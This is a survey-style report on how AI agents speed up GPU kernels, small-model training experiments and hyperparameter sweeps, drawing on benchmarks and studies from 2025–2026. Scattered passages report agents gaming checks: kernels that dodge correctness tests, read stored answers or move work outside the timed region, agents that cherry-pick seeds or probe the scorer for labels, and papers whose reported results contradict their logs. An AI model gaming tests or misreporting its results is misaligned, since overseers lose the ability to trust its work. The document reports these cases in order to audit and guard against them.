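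The software around a model can affect results as much as the model does. In a separate kernel task in the Anthropic system card, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a best speedup of 190x with the standard set-up, below its predecessor's 252x, but 427x with an experimental set-up. Claude Mythos Preview reached 399x with the standard set-up. Anthropic treats a 300x speedup as equivalent to 40 hours of human work.

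The strongest results of late 2026 come from harder benchmarks. As of 11 November, Dumoulin's system ranked first on three public leaderboards of SOL-ExecBench, a benchmark that runs on NVIDIA's B200 chips. Across 209 problems, the system's kernels were 4.4 times as fast as the benchmark's reference versions. Its agents received only the PyTorch definition of each problem, without example kernels or official scores.

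Some recent models also change the algorithm, whereas earlier ones mostly rewrote the code for the same algorithm. *Omokage* (2026) studied kernels for scientific computing. One kernel solves a system of equations in a long series of steps, each of which needs the result of the previous one. Four models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, replaced this with an algorithm that starts from an approximate solution and improves it in a few rounds. Gemini 4 Neon and GPT-6.2 Astra each changed the algorithm on five kernels, and Fable 5.2 did so on three. No open-weight model changed the algorithm on any kernel.

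Models have less of an advantage on operations that automatic tools already handle well. PyTorch has a compiler that speeds up ordinary code without any AI. *KernelBench-Verified* (July 2026), a stricter version of KernelBench, found that models rarely beat this compiler on operations where arithmetic takes most of the time. They did better where moving data is the bottleneck, because they could merge operations and avoid storing intermediate results, but that comparison was with PyTorch without the compiler. These findings are hard to reconcile with *CUDA Agent*, whose kernels beat the compiler on nearly all the original KernelBench tasks. *CUDA Agent*'s special training and the stricter checks in *KernelBench-Verified* may each explain part of the difference.

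### Kernels in real use

Companies have also used automated search on code they run every day. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a system in which Gemini models propose changes to programs, an automatic evaluator scores the resulting programs, and a database keeps the best as starting points for further changes.

One of AlphaEvolve's tasks was to speed up a matrix multiplication kernel used in training Gemini itself. TPUs, Google's AI chips, multiply large matrices in smaller blocks, and the best block size depends on the shape of the matrices and on the hardware. The white paper, *AlphaEvolve*, explains that the system searched for a rule to choose the block size and timed each candidate on TPUs. It searched on half of the matrix shapes engineers had used in practice and kept the other half for testing. The rule it found made the kernel 23% faster on average than the one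 human experts had designed, and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

The work took days of automated experiments and replaced weeks of human effort according to the announcement, or several months according to the white paper. By either estimate, engineering time fell by a much larger proportion than training time. Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2025) similarly reports that automation cut development time from weeks to hours. In one case study, most configurations ran 1.2 to 2 times as fast as before, and none ran slower.

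The design of the Gemini experiment also made checking easier. The block size changes only how the chip divides up the work, so every candidate was correct by construction. In a second task, AlphaEvolve edited compiler-generated code for attention, the operation that lets a language model relate words to one another. These edits could introduce errors, so the team compared each version with the original on random inputs during the search. Before Google could use the final version, which made the attention kernel 32% faster, human experts did a slower check and confirmed that it was correct for all possible inputs.

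### Why a fast check is not always a sound one

Sakana AI skipped that slower check at first. In February 2025, its paper *The AI CUDA Engineer* reported that an automated system had sped up 186 of the 250 KernelBench tasks by a median of 1.52x, and some operations by 50x or more. Outside users could not reproduce the speedups. One of them, quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2025), found that a flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory had let the system avoid the correctness check in some cases, so those kernels received credit for speed without being shown to be correct. Sakana AI admitted the problem within days, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025).

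METR had run into a similar problem. It removed one suspiciously fast result because the kernel had probably been given the memory that held the correct answer, so it could return that answer without calculating it.

The tasks can also be flawed. In one type, the kernel must average a set of numbers that always add up to 1. The answer is the same for every input, so a kernel can return a constant without doing the calculation. In other tasks, all the correct outputs lie between −0.01 and 0.01, so with a tolerance of 0.01, a kernel that always returns zero passes.

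In follow-up work at Sakana AI, Lange and colleagues ran their new system on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13x, which fell to 1.49x when they excluded the flawed tasks. They then built a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench, which tests each kernel with several inputs and starting conditions and also covers the backward pass, the computation used to adjust a network's parameters during training. Forward kernels ran up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch, but the gains for backward kernels were smaller. For some simple operations, the kernels also lost speed on input sizes that the search had not used.

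As another safeguard, the Stanford lab suggests comparing each measured time with the limits of the hardware. Multiplying two matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers takes about 137 billion operations. An H100 can do at most about 990 trillion such operations per second, so the multiplication needs at least 0.138 milliseconds. A faster time suggests an error in the test or a kernel that skips work.

However, skipping work can be legitimate. In *Omokage*, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 126% of the calculated hardware limit on a kernel for predicting how RNA folds. It did so by skipping candidate solutions that could not affect the answer, a technique specialists already knew. An automatic rule would have flagged this kernel along with the fraudulent ones, and only someone who read the code could tell them apart.

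Several groups therefore review the code of their best results. For each of 59 problems, *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* took the fastest kernel from Sakana AI's archive of about 30,000, moving to the next fastest whenever the review found that a kernel exploited the test or merely called PyTorch. The creator of an independent leaderboard reports in Manifund's *kernelbench an independent benchmark for ai automated gpu kernel engineering* that audits have disqualified several impressive-looking results.

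Results from newer models still need review. In Anthropic's code-speedup test, Claude Mythos Preview found a function that ran outside the timed part of the program and moved all the relevant computation into it. Anthropic excluded such attempts from the scores, and people checked the best results by hand. The Stanford lab warns that even after developers fix the known exploits, new ones appear that are often harder to detect.

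Reviewing a kernel takes much longer than timing it, but only the few kernels that someone wants to use or publish need review. The search can still rely on the fast check. However, a false result can become the starting point for later rounds, and the search then spends its time improving an exploit.

### What a timing leaves out

Even an accurate timing of a correct kernel doesn't measure everything that matters in training. METR notes that KernelBench covers only running a model, not training it, and that in real projects a kernel's effect on the whole model's performance and on training stability also matters. A training run may call the same kernel in each of hundreds of thousands of steps. Random rounding errors largely cancel out over that many steps, but errors biased in one direction can build up until training becomes unstable. A comparison on a few random inputs can't reveal this.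 A tighter tolerance lowers the risk, but ruling it out takes a training run of days or weeks.

KernelBench also runs on a single GPU, so it leaves out the traffic between chips. Nor does a timing show what share of a whole run the kernel takes up. If that share is f and the kernel becomes s times as fast, the new running time as a fraction of the old one is

1 − f + f/s.

If a kernel that takes 10% of a run's time becomes twice as fast, the whole run takes 95% as long as before. A 30-day run would finish a day and a half sooner. Even a kernel that took no time would save only three days. The table shows how much shorter the run becomes in other cases.

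| Kernel's share of the run | Kernel 2x as fast | 10x as fast | 50x as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 9% | 9.8% |
| 50% | 25% | 45% | 49% |
| 100% | 50% | 90% | 98% |

The Gemini result fits this pattern. A 23% speedup cuts a kernel's running time by about 19%, so a 1% saving in total training time implies that the kernel took up roughly 5% of the run.

Gains can be much larger when a search works on a whole program that nobody has optimized heavily. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the payments company Klarna used the system to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Google's engineers had probably already removed most of the easy inefficiencies from Gemini's training code, leaving less for a search to find.

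## What do AI agents achieve when each experiment trains a model for minutes or hours?

An experiment that trains a small model takes longer than timing a kernel, but it can test almost any idea about training, from a different learning rate to a new architecture. With five-minute runs, an agent can test about a hundred ideas overnight on one GPU. In 2026, agents working this way improved well-tuned training code, set several public records and, on one problem, beat two researchers by a wide margin. Most of the gains came from tuning and combining known techniques. Some gains disappeared when researchers repeated the measurements or moved to a larger model.

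### A hundred experiments overnight

In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), a small kit that lets a coding agent improve the training of a language model on a single GPU. One file contains the model, the optimizer and the training loop, and the agent may change anything in it. A second file, which the agent may not touch, prepares the data and computes the score. The person in charge writes only the instructions, in plain English. Each round has four steps:

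1. The agent edits the training file, which takes about 30 seconds.
2. The program trains a model for exactly five minutes, not counting start-up and compilation.
3. The agent reads the score, which is the number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it has not seen. Lower is better.
4. The agent keeps the change if the score improved and reverts it if not, then takes another 30 seconds or so to plan the next experiment.

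Karpathy expects about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 while the user sleeps. SkyPilot, which makes a tool for running cloud computing jobs, puts the rate at about ten an hour because editing and planning also take time. In Karpathy's first overnight run, the agent found about 20 improvements. Together they cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, by 11%.

SkyPilot then gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 16 GPUs instead of one. In eight hours, the agent submitted about 910 experiments, and about 700 of them produced valid results. One GPU would have finished about 80, so 16 times as many GPUs produced about nine times as many valid results. The score fell from 1.003 to 0.974, for less than $300 in total. SkyPilot estimates, based on a simulation, that one GPU would have needed 72 hours to reach that score.

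The extra GPUs also changed how the agent searched. With 16 GPUs, it tested 10 to 13 variants at a time instead of trying one change after another, and these included combinations of settings that might help only together. In one five-minute wave, it tried six widths for the model's layers and found that wider was better. SkyPilot considers this the most valuable discovery of the run.

Most of the total gain came from the first 200 experiments, which mainly tuned settings such as the learning rate and lowered the score by 0.022. The next 220 lowered it by 0.004, the following 280 by about 0.003, and the last 200 by almost nothing. Even the 0.003 is uncertain, because three of the GPUs were H200s, which are faster than the other thirteen, and identical code scored about 0.005 lower on them. SkyPilot measured at least one of its late records on an H200, so part of the late gain may come from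 the chip.

### What a five-minute limit rewards

Every candidate trains for five minutes, so the agent can compare any two changes directly, even if one doubles the size of the model. But the search finds the model that learns most in five minutes on a particular chip, and Karpathy notes that results from different machines are not comparable.

The time limit favours changes that allow more training steps. In SkyPilot's run, halving the amount of data per step helped for this reason. Models with more layers performed worse or crashed, and the widest model also performed worse because it could not complete enough steps to benefit from its size. A laboratory planning a two-month run has little reason to expect the same choices to work best.

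Even a small difference in the number of steps could change the ranking. The H200s completed about 9% more steps in five minutes than the H100s. A lower learning rate at the end of training sometimes won on the H100s but consistently lost on the H200s. Without being told to, the agent began screening ideas on the H100s and confirming the best two or three on the H200s.

Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) reports the best published result on Karpathy's task as of June. Recursive's system follows many lines of research at once, combines promising ones, and checks results for noise and for exploits of the scoring. Its main competition was a public project in which dozens of people and hundreds of their agents worked on the same task. After Recursive removed some minor exploits from that project's best solution, the solution averaged 0.9372 over ten seeds. Recursive's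 own solution reached 0.9109. (Recursive took both measurements on a B200, a newer chip, so neither is comparable with SkyPilot's 0.974.)

In a second trial, the system started from a plain model trained with AdamW and improved its score from 1.059 to 0.9344, which also beat the public project. Recursive cautions that the system may not have rediscovered the public techniques independently, because its underlying language models may have learned many of them in training. The best solutions combined changes to the architecture, the optimizer, the attention mechanism and several other parts, and no single change explains the results.

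### Who sets the records in the NanoGPT speedrun

Before agents joined the NanoGPT speedrun, where Muon was first shown to work on language models, people had cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes in under two years, a 31-fold speedup. In April 2026, METR analysed the 77 public records, which 36 contributors had set.

METR rated how non-obvious each idea was and traced where it came from. Shallow and moderate ideas, such as installing a newer version of a library or adjusting a schedule, accounted for a factor of about 21, leaving only about 1.5 for deeper ideas, including Muon. Techniques imported from papers and libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing work 3.0, and ideas invented for the contest 1.6.

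Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person, and METR rated all four as shallow to moderate. One of these agents, Station, found that the compiled code had been silently ignoring a setting, a bug people had missed for months. METR warns against concluding much from four cases. Recent human records look similar, and the history doesn't show how many failed attempts came before each success, how much computing power the agents used or how closely people directed them. By June, Recursive's system had lowered the record again, from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds.

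Agents that start from simple code must improve it much more to match the best human results. The search by Si and colleagues, with its 25-minute tests, cut training time from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes in ten rounds, but the human record was below 2.1 minutes. The method did better on a task with a shorter history, using RL to improve a small model's mathematics. It raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%, while the best student in a Stanford course that set the same task reached 68.8%. The 0.6-point lead could be luck, since the agents' score came from the best of 500 ideas.

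### Eighteen models on the same problem

Prime Intellect, a company that trains models and builds tools for autonomous research, tested two agents on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of time. Contestants may change only the optimizer and related settings. In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026), the agents made about 10,000 runs in two weeks. Each run took 1.4 GPU-hours on average, or roughly ten minutes on a machine with eight GPUs. Claude Code reached the target loss in 2,930 steps, beating the human record of 2,990, but both agents needed new human records to build on.

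The agents themselves caused some of the delay. Ten-minute tests bring little benefit while an agent is idle, and Claude Code was idle for about 22 hours in its first session because it kept stopping to ask for directions, despite instructions to continue.

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August, covers 153 runs with 18 models, each on eight H200 GPUs. The agents had no internet access, so they could not copy new human records. Their starting code needed 3,290 steps to reach the target loss, while the best human entry needed 2,600. To claim a record, an agent had to train its recipe eight times and show an average loss below the target by a margin that would occur by chance about once in a thousand attempts. A single training run takes ten minutes, which is enough for a first test of an idea, but confirming a record takes more than an hour.

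The table shows how much of the gap between the starting code and the human record each model's best run closed.

| Model | Gap closed after 24 hours | Gap closed by the end | Length of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 | 24% | 52% | 3.6 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 days |
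| GPT-5.5 | 8% | 8% | 1.1 days |

Fable 5 made as much progress on its first day as in the following week. The runs differ in length, but Fable 5 and Opus 5 still lead when every model has the same amount of time, number of experiments or amount of generated text.

Prime Intellect found that the models proposed similar ideas, none of them fundamentally new, and differed mainly in how they ran experiments. Weaker models gave up on an idea after one bad run, or after a crash caused by their own code. Stronger models reran experiments with borderline results using three seeds, and retested rejected ideas after the rest of the recipe had changed. When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped, it tested pairs of changes that were harmful separately but useful together.

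Good experimental practice can partly make up for slow tests by getting more information from each one. Prime Intellect deliberately did not tell the agents that the same code with the same seed gives slightly different results each time. The agent discovered this in 42 of the runs. This variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so an agent that compares two recipes on the same seed can detect smaller improvements without extra runs.

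The ranking of the models is approximate. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and after a day continued only the most promising one. At that point, two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps, or 8% of the whole gap.

### Two-hour runs on a safety problem

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes an Anthropic project in which each test took up to two hours. The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model when only a weaker model can label the training data. Researchers use it to study a future problem, in which people will have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The weak model had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong model had 4 billion.

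The score is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

W is the weak teacher's accuracy, C is the student's accuracy when trained on correct labels, and S is the student's accuracy when trained only on the teacher's labels. If W is 60%, C is 80% and S is 75%, the student has recovered 0.75 of the gap between W and C.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a task about judging chat responses and reached 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. They worked 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000.

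The comparison favours the agents in some respects. Two people working eight hours a day for a week would put in 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total. The people also tuned known methods, while the agents could devise new ones. The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which gave them many chances to fit the test data. Some exploited this by picking lucky seeds, or by changing one answer at a time and using the score to work out which label was correct.

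Wen and colleagues therefore tried two of the methods on new data. The best one also worked on both mathematics and coding tasks, but the other worked only on mathematics. They then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which is within the noise.

This failure is limited evidence, because the method tested had scored 0.78 in the original task, while another had scored 0.97. Wen and colleagues also suspect that they extracted the larger model's preferences poorly, since they tried only one simple way. They still conclude that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents worked with. If so, two-hour tests speed up the search for a method, but finding out whether it works in production still requires a slow test.

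Running several agents in parallel helped most when each began with a different research direction. Without assigned directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches, such as training the student on its own predictions. They also progressed more slowly and reached a lower final score.

The short runs also mattered because each agent could fit at least 44 consecutive fine-tuning runs into about 89 hours of work. If each run took a week, 44 runs would take about ten months.

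### Training a model on the results of experiments

An agent normally learns from its experiments only by reading the results. Si and colleagues also tried using RL to train an open model, Qwen3-30B, to propose better ideas. They ran each idea to determine its reward. In the pretraining task, the reward was 1 divided by the loss after 25 minutes of training, or zero if the code failed to run. Each round tested 128 ideas on 1,024 GPUs.

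The average reward rose from 0.194 to 0.246 after 68 rounds, and average accuracy in the mathematics task rose from 25% to 34% after 40 rounds. The best idea in each round did not improve in either task, and in research the best idea usually matters more than the average one.

The model had learned to avoid risky ideas. In the pretraining task, versions of two simple changes made up 51 of its 128 ideas at the start and 119 by the end. One change replaced a standard component of the network with a similar one, and the other averaged the network's parameters over the course of training. The model also spent less time reasoning before it answered. Si and colleagues think this is because longer reasoning led to more complicated ideas, which were more likely to crash and earn no reward.

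Fewer crashes could account for most of the higher average. The unmodified training code had a loss of 3.255, so an idea that matched it would score about 0.307. If every idea that ran scored that much, increasing the share that ran from 63% to 80% would raise the average from 0.194 to 0.246. The model may have learned to write changes that run without learning which ones lower the loss.

Training of this kind depends heavily on fast tests. The 68 rounds had to run in sequence, so at 25 minutes each they took at least 28 hours. If each test lasted a month, the same rounds would take more than five years. Si and colleagues briefly tried a few remedies for the loss of variety, including a penalty for similar ideas, and saw no clear benefit.

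### Agents and people as budgets grow

Whether an agent or a person does better can depend on the budget. In RE-Bench, the 2024 benchmark in which agents beat human experts on the kernel task, agents did better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones. In July 2026, METR proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement, and below which the agent is better value.

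METR estimated that cutting the NanoGPT speedrun's training time by 1% takes a person about 16 hours, which costs about $2,500 at $150 an hour. It based this on interviews with two leading contributors and a language model's estimates of the work behind each record. An agent that has spent x dollars is therefore at its horizon if it has cut the time by x/2,500 percent, as much as a person would for the same money. An agent with a horizon of $3,000, for example, has cut the training time by 1.2% when it has spent that much.

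Six models each had up to five days and $10,000 to improve on the record from March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest and cut the record time by about 1.5%. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of $2,300 and cut the time by about 1%. The contest's maintainer called the agents' work "mostly fiddling with knobs" and judged that only about half of GPT-5.5's speedup and 60% of Opus 4.8's came from changes worth accepting.

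The horizons depend strongly on the estimate of human effort. If a 1% gain costs $1,000 of human work, they fall to $160 for GPT-5.5 and $120 for Opus 4.8. If it costs $10,000, they rise to $9,400 and $14,400.

An agent that finds an improvement for $1,000 may not find another as large for a second $1,000. METR suggests that agents can find only certain kinds of improvement, and that once they have found most of those, more spending brings little, while people can still find other kinds.

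Agents and people also spend their budgets differently, which matters for slower research. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the agents' costs, although METR thinks a more efficient set-up would lower this. The two human contributors together spent $6,000 to $8,000 on GPUs for 25 records, or about $300 per record. The six records they described in detail took about 23 hours of work each, worth about $3,500. Most of that effort went into thinking, and one contributor said that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute".

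Agents' costs therefore rise by a larger factor than contributors' when experiments become more expensive. Suppose an agent spends $3,000, of which $2,400 goes on experiments. If each experiment cost ten times as much, the same search would cost $24,600. A contributor's total cost would less than double if they ran the same number of experiments as before. Longer training runs make each experiment more expensive because they occupy the same GPUs for longer.

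METR's figures probably understate what newer models can do. On Prime Intellect's task, Fable 5 closed two and a half times as much of the gap in a day as Opus 4.8, and five times as much as GPT-5.5. In June, Recursive improved the speedrun record by 2.8%, which would cost about $7,000 in human work at METR's rate.

### When faster tests do not help

Faster chips made little difference in a study of agents that wrote whole research papers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, had three agents choose a question, run the experiments and write up the results. The agents produced 117 papers across 13 areas of computer science, and none of the papers were good enough for a leading conference.

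An AI reviewer that read only the manuscripts rated Claude Code's papers about as highly as the average human submission to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Other AI reviewers, which could also inspect the code and logs, gave lower ratings. Reported results did not match the logs in 5% of the papers by OpenAI's Codex, 31% of Claude Code's and 77% of Kimi Code's. Other papers drew conclusions from one model and one small dataset, or left out parts of the planned experiment.

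Zhang and colleagues then used a faster chip to repeat the eight topics that needed GPUs. The papers did not get consistently better, and the researchers ruled out computing power as the bottleneck. Because a faster chip also shortens each test, test delay was probably not the main limit either. Shorter tests do not help an agent that stops early or makes up its results. Kimi Code took only about four hours per paper and did not use all the time it had for experiments.

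This is consistent with SkyPilot's result, where more GPUs made the search about nine times as fast. Shorter delays help when it is already clear what to measure. SkyPilot's agent received a reliable score after every run and only had to improve it, whereas the agents that wrote papers had to decide which experiments would support their claims. In the study, Claude Code spent the longest on experiments and had the fewest that were too small or incomplete, which suggests that time still had some value, but a comparison of three agents is weak evidence for a general rule.

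*Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which much also depended on choosing what to measure. AI agents competed in a public challenge to predict how human cells respond when scientists suppress a gene. The organizers scored only two entries a day, so the agents got 47 official scores over 34 days. In that time they ran 4,550 experiments of their own and judged them with a proxy for the official score. They revised the proxy when the two scores disagreed. Its correlation with the official score rose from 0.24 to as much as 0.88, and the team climbed from 608th place to 123rd out of 1,458.

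The largest single gain began when the researcher in charge noticed that one of the six parts of the official score had been zero for every entry. That part gave no credit until the error fell below a threshold. The system then added the underlying error to its own measurements, so the agents could see progress on that part before the official score changed.

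## How can a hyperparameter sweep be cut short?

A hyperparameter sweep is slow because settings affect one another. For instance, the best learning rate depends on how much data the model processes per step, so tuning one setting at a time can miss the best combination. Five values for each of four settings make 625 combinations, and fully testing each one requires a complete training run.

Many runs in a sweep look poor long before they end, so researchers can stop them and use the machines for more promising ones. This leaves the model unchanged, unlike tuning a small model and carrying its settings over to a large one. The risk is that a stopped run would have finished ahead of those that continued.

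### Successive halving

The simplest such method, successive halving, comes from research on bandits. *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (Jamieson and Talwalkar, 2015) applied it to hyperparameters. The method trains every setting briefly, drops the worst half, trains the rest for longer, and repeats until one setting is left. Many later versions keep the best third instead. The table shows how this works with 81 settings and a full run of 81 hours.

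| Round | Settings still running | Hours each has trained by the end | Machine-hours used in the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 27 | 3 | 54 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 54 |
| 4 | 3 | 27 | 54 |
| 5 | 1 | 81 | 54 |

The total is 297 machine-hours, assuming that each run uses one machine and that surviving runs continue from where they paused. Training all 81 settings in full would take 6,561 machine-hours, 22 times as many. How much waiting this saves depends on the number of machines.

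| Machines | All 81 settings trained in full | Halving: winner chosen | Halving: winner fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,561 hours (273 days) | 243 hours (10 days) | 297 hours (12 days) |
| 9 | 729 hours (30 days) | 39 hours | 93 hours |
| 81 | 81 hours | 27 hours | 81 hours |

With 81 machines, halving doesn't produce a fully trained model any sooner than the full sweep, because the winner still has to train for 81 hours. But it frees 54 of the machines after the first hour and picks the winner after 27 hours.

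Jamieson and Talwalkar assume only that each run's loss eventually settles, at an unknown speed. A setting that looks bad might therefore still improve, so nobody can rule it out for certain. Comparing two runs is safe only when both are close enough to their final losses. If their final losses differ by 0.02, for example, their order is sure to be right once each run is less than 0.01 from its final loss. Settings that learn slowly or end close together therefore need more training before a cut. In most of Jamieson and Talwalkar's experiments, halving reached about the same accuracy as the baseline methods roughly ten times as fast.

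### What Hyperband and ASHA add

Successive halving leaves one choice to the user. With a fixed budget, starting with more settings means training each one for less time before the first cut. Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016), in *Hyperband*, avoid the choice by running several versions of halving. For a full run of 81 hours, Hyperband uses five:

- 81 settings, with the first cut after 1 hour
- 27 settings, with the first cut after 3 hours
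- 9 settings, with the first cut after 9 hours
- 6 settings, with the first cut after 27 hours
- 5 settings, all trained for the full 81 hours

The last version is ordinary random search, which doesn't stop configurations early for learning slowly. Running all five versions takes about 1,400 machine-hours, nearly five times as many as running the first alone.

In tests on three image datasets, Hyperband was more than 20 times as fast as random search. On two of them, using only the Hyperband schedule that stops runs earliest worked even better. On the third, a method that combined early stopping with learning from previous results beat Hyperband. According to *DEHB* (2021), Hyperband can fall behind such methods in longer searches because it picks settings at random and doesn't use the results of those it has already tried.

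Hyperband also wastes time when it runs on many machines, because a round ends only when its slowest run does. *A System for Massively Parallel Hyperparameter Tuning* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2018) describes ASHA, short for asynchronous successive halving, which removes this wait by giving each machine a new job as soon as it is free. The machine continues a run that is in the best third of those that have reached its stage so far. If there is no such run, it starts one with a new random setting.

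ASHA sometimes continues a run that it would have stopped if it had waited for the other runs. In the first round, the expected number of such mistakes is about the square root of the number of settings, or roughly 9 for 81 settings and 100 for 10,000. In return, no machine sits idle. On an image task in which training times varied widely, 25 machines reached a target error in less than 25 minutes, compared with about 700 minutes for one machine.

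The ASHA team also used 500 machines to tune an older type of language model. The search found a good setting in about the time one full training run takes. That was three times as fast as Google's tuning service Vizier, which ran without its early-stopping feature because of a bug. If a full run takes a month, though, a search on 500 machines still needs at least a month to produce a fully trained model.

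### Predicting the rest of a run

Learning-curve extrapolation estimates a run's final score from its first part, so a sweep can end before any run does. The simplest way is to fit a formula such as

L(t) = a + b·t^(−c)

to the losses so far, where t is the training time and a is the level at which the loss would settle. Newer methods learn the usual shapes of such curves from examples. *Empirical Gaussian Processes* (2026) tests one on neural networks trained on 35 datasets. It predicted the rest of the curve more accurately than power-law formulas, especially when it had seen only a small part. Fredsgaard, Andersen and Schmidt (2026), in *ICICLE*, trained a small network on artificial curves to help decide which paused run to resume. It chose about as well as its predecessor on three benchmarks, with less than a tenth of the parameters.

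For language models, Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, found a regularity that makes prediction easier. If they divided each loss curve by its final loss, the curves of small and large models nearly coincided, provided that three things matched. One was the learning-rate schedule, the plan for changing the learning rate during training. Another was the number of training tokens per parameter. The third was the optimizer's timescale,

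τ = B/(ηλD),

where B is the number of tokens per step, η the learning rate, λ the weight decay and D the total number of tokens. It measures over what fraction of the run the AdamW optimizer averages its updates.

Researchers can therefore take the shape of the large model's loss curve from a fully trained small model, then use a partial run of the large model to set the curve's height. For example, suppose the small model's loss after 30% of training was 1.10 times its final loss. If the large model's loss is 2.75 at the same point, its predicted final loss is 2.75/1.10 = 2.50. The actual method fits a stretch of the curve instead of a single point, which reduces the effect of noise.

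Bergsma and colleagues tested this on sweeps of weight decay. With a model of 1.7 billion parameters, the setting they picked after 30% of training ended with almost the same loss as the best one. With 3.3 billion parameters, 10% of training was enough. For a 30-day run, that would cut the wait to between three and nine days. Picking the run with the lowest loss so far also worked at first for the larger model, but it failed for the smaller one.

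### When the early leader loses

Some settings slow a model's progress at first but help it later. One is the length of warmup, the period at the start of training in which the learning rate rises from zero to its peak. Topollai and Choromanska (2026), in *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains*, trained a 60-million-parameter model with a high peak rate and warmups of different lengths. After 8,000 updates, the best completed warmup was 768 updates long, but after 128,000 updates, the best was 30,000 updates long. A sweep that first dropped runs at 8,000 updates would have evaluated the eventual winner less than a third of the way through its warmup.

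Their simplified model of training shows how this reversal can happen. Small early steps remove some errors more slowly, but they also leave less of another kind of error that takes a long time to disappear. After n further steps, the loss with warmup minus the loss without it is

C·pⁿ − D·qⁿ,

where C and D are positive and p is smaller than q. The first term is the cost of warmup and the second its benefit. If the cost is larger at the start, warmup looks worse until the cost has faded, and better from then on. In one worked example, the run with warmup was behind until step 25, then settled at about a quarter of the other run's loss.

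Because the pattern is regular, short runs can still predict the best warmup for long ones. Topollai and Choromanska fitted a formula to the first 32,000 updates and used it to choose warmups for runs of 50,000 to 128,000. Runs with the chosen warmups ended with a loss on average 0.0016 above the lowest for any warmup tested, compared with 0.0138 for a standard warmup of 1,000 updates. A simpler rule, which finds the best warmup as a fraction of the run and keeps that fraction for longer runs, did about as well at 0.0017. The formula had a clear advantage only when it was fitted to just three short runs.

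Weight decay can cause the same kind of reversal. A run that uses it may start behind a run without it and overtake later. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, trace this to the learning rate divided by the overall size of the parameters. Weight decay keeps the parameters small, which keeps this ratio high. When they adjusted the learning rate of a run without weight decay to match this ratio, the two loss curves stayed within about 0.005 of each other on average.

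The ranking of optimizers can also change during training. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven optimizers on models of up to 1.2 billion parameters. Some loss curves crossed several times while the learning rate was falling, so the paper recommends comparing optimizers only at the end of training.

Researchers can prevent some loss curves from crossing by changing how they set up the sweep. In sweeps over batch size, they usually keep the weight decay fixed, which changes the timescale τ from run to run. Bergsma and colleagues found that the loss curves then cross. When they adjusted the weight decay to keep τ constant, the runs stayed in the same order throughout, and a quarter of the training was enough to find the best one.

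### Lowering the learning rate to see the loss

A high learning rate also hides progress. *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay* (2026) describes a common explanation that compares training to moving down a river valley. With large steps, the model bounces between the valley's slopes as it moves downstream, so its loss stays high even if it has travelled far. When the learning rate falls, the model sinks to the valley floor and most of the improvement appears. A run with a low learning rate can therefore look better halfway through even though it has made less progress.

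The popular cosine schedule lowers the learning rate gradually over the whole run, so a run stopped halfway still has a high rate, and its loss isn't what a run planned for half the length would have reached. Researchers can instead keep the rate constant after warmup and lower it only in a short final phase. They can then save the model at any point, run the final phase on a copy to see what loss it reaches, and continue the original at the constant rate.

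In the example with 81 settings, suppose that for each comparison, a copy of each remaining run trained for an extra quarter of the run's time so far while its learning rate fell. The copies would add 81 machine-hours over the four comparisons, bringing the total to 378, still about 6% of the full sweep.

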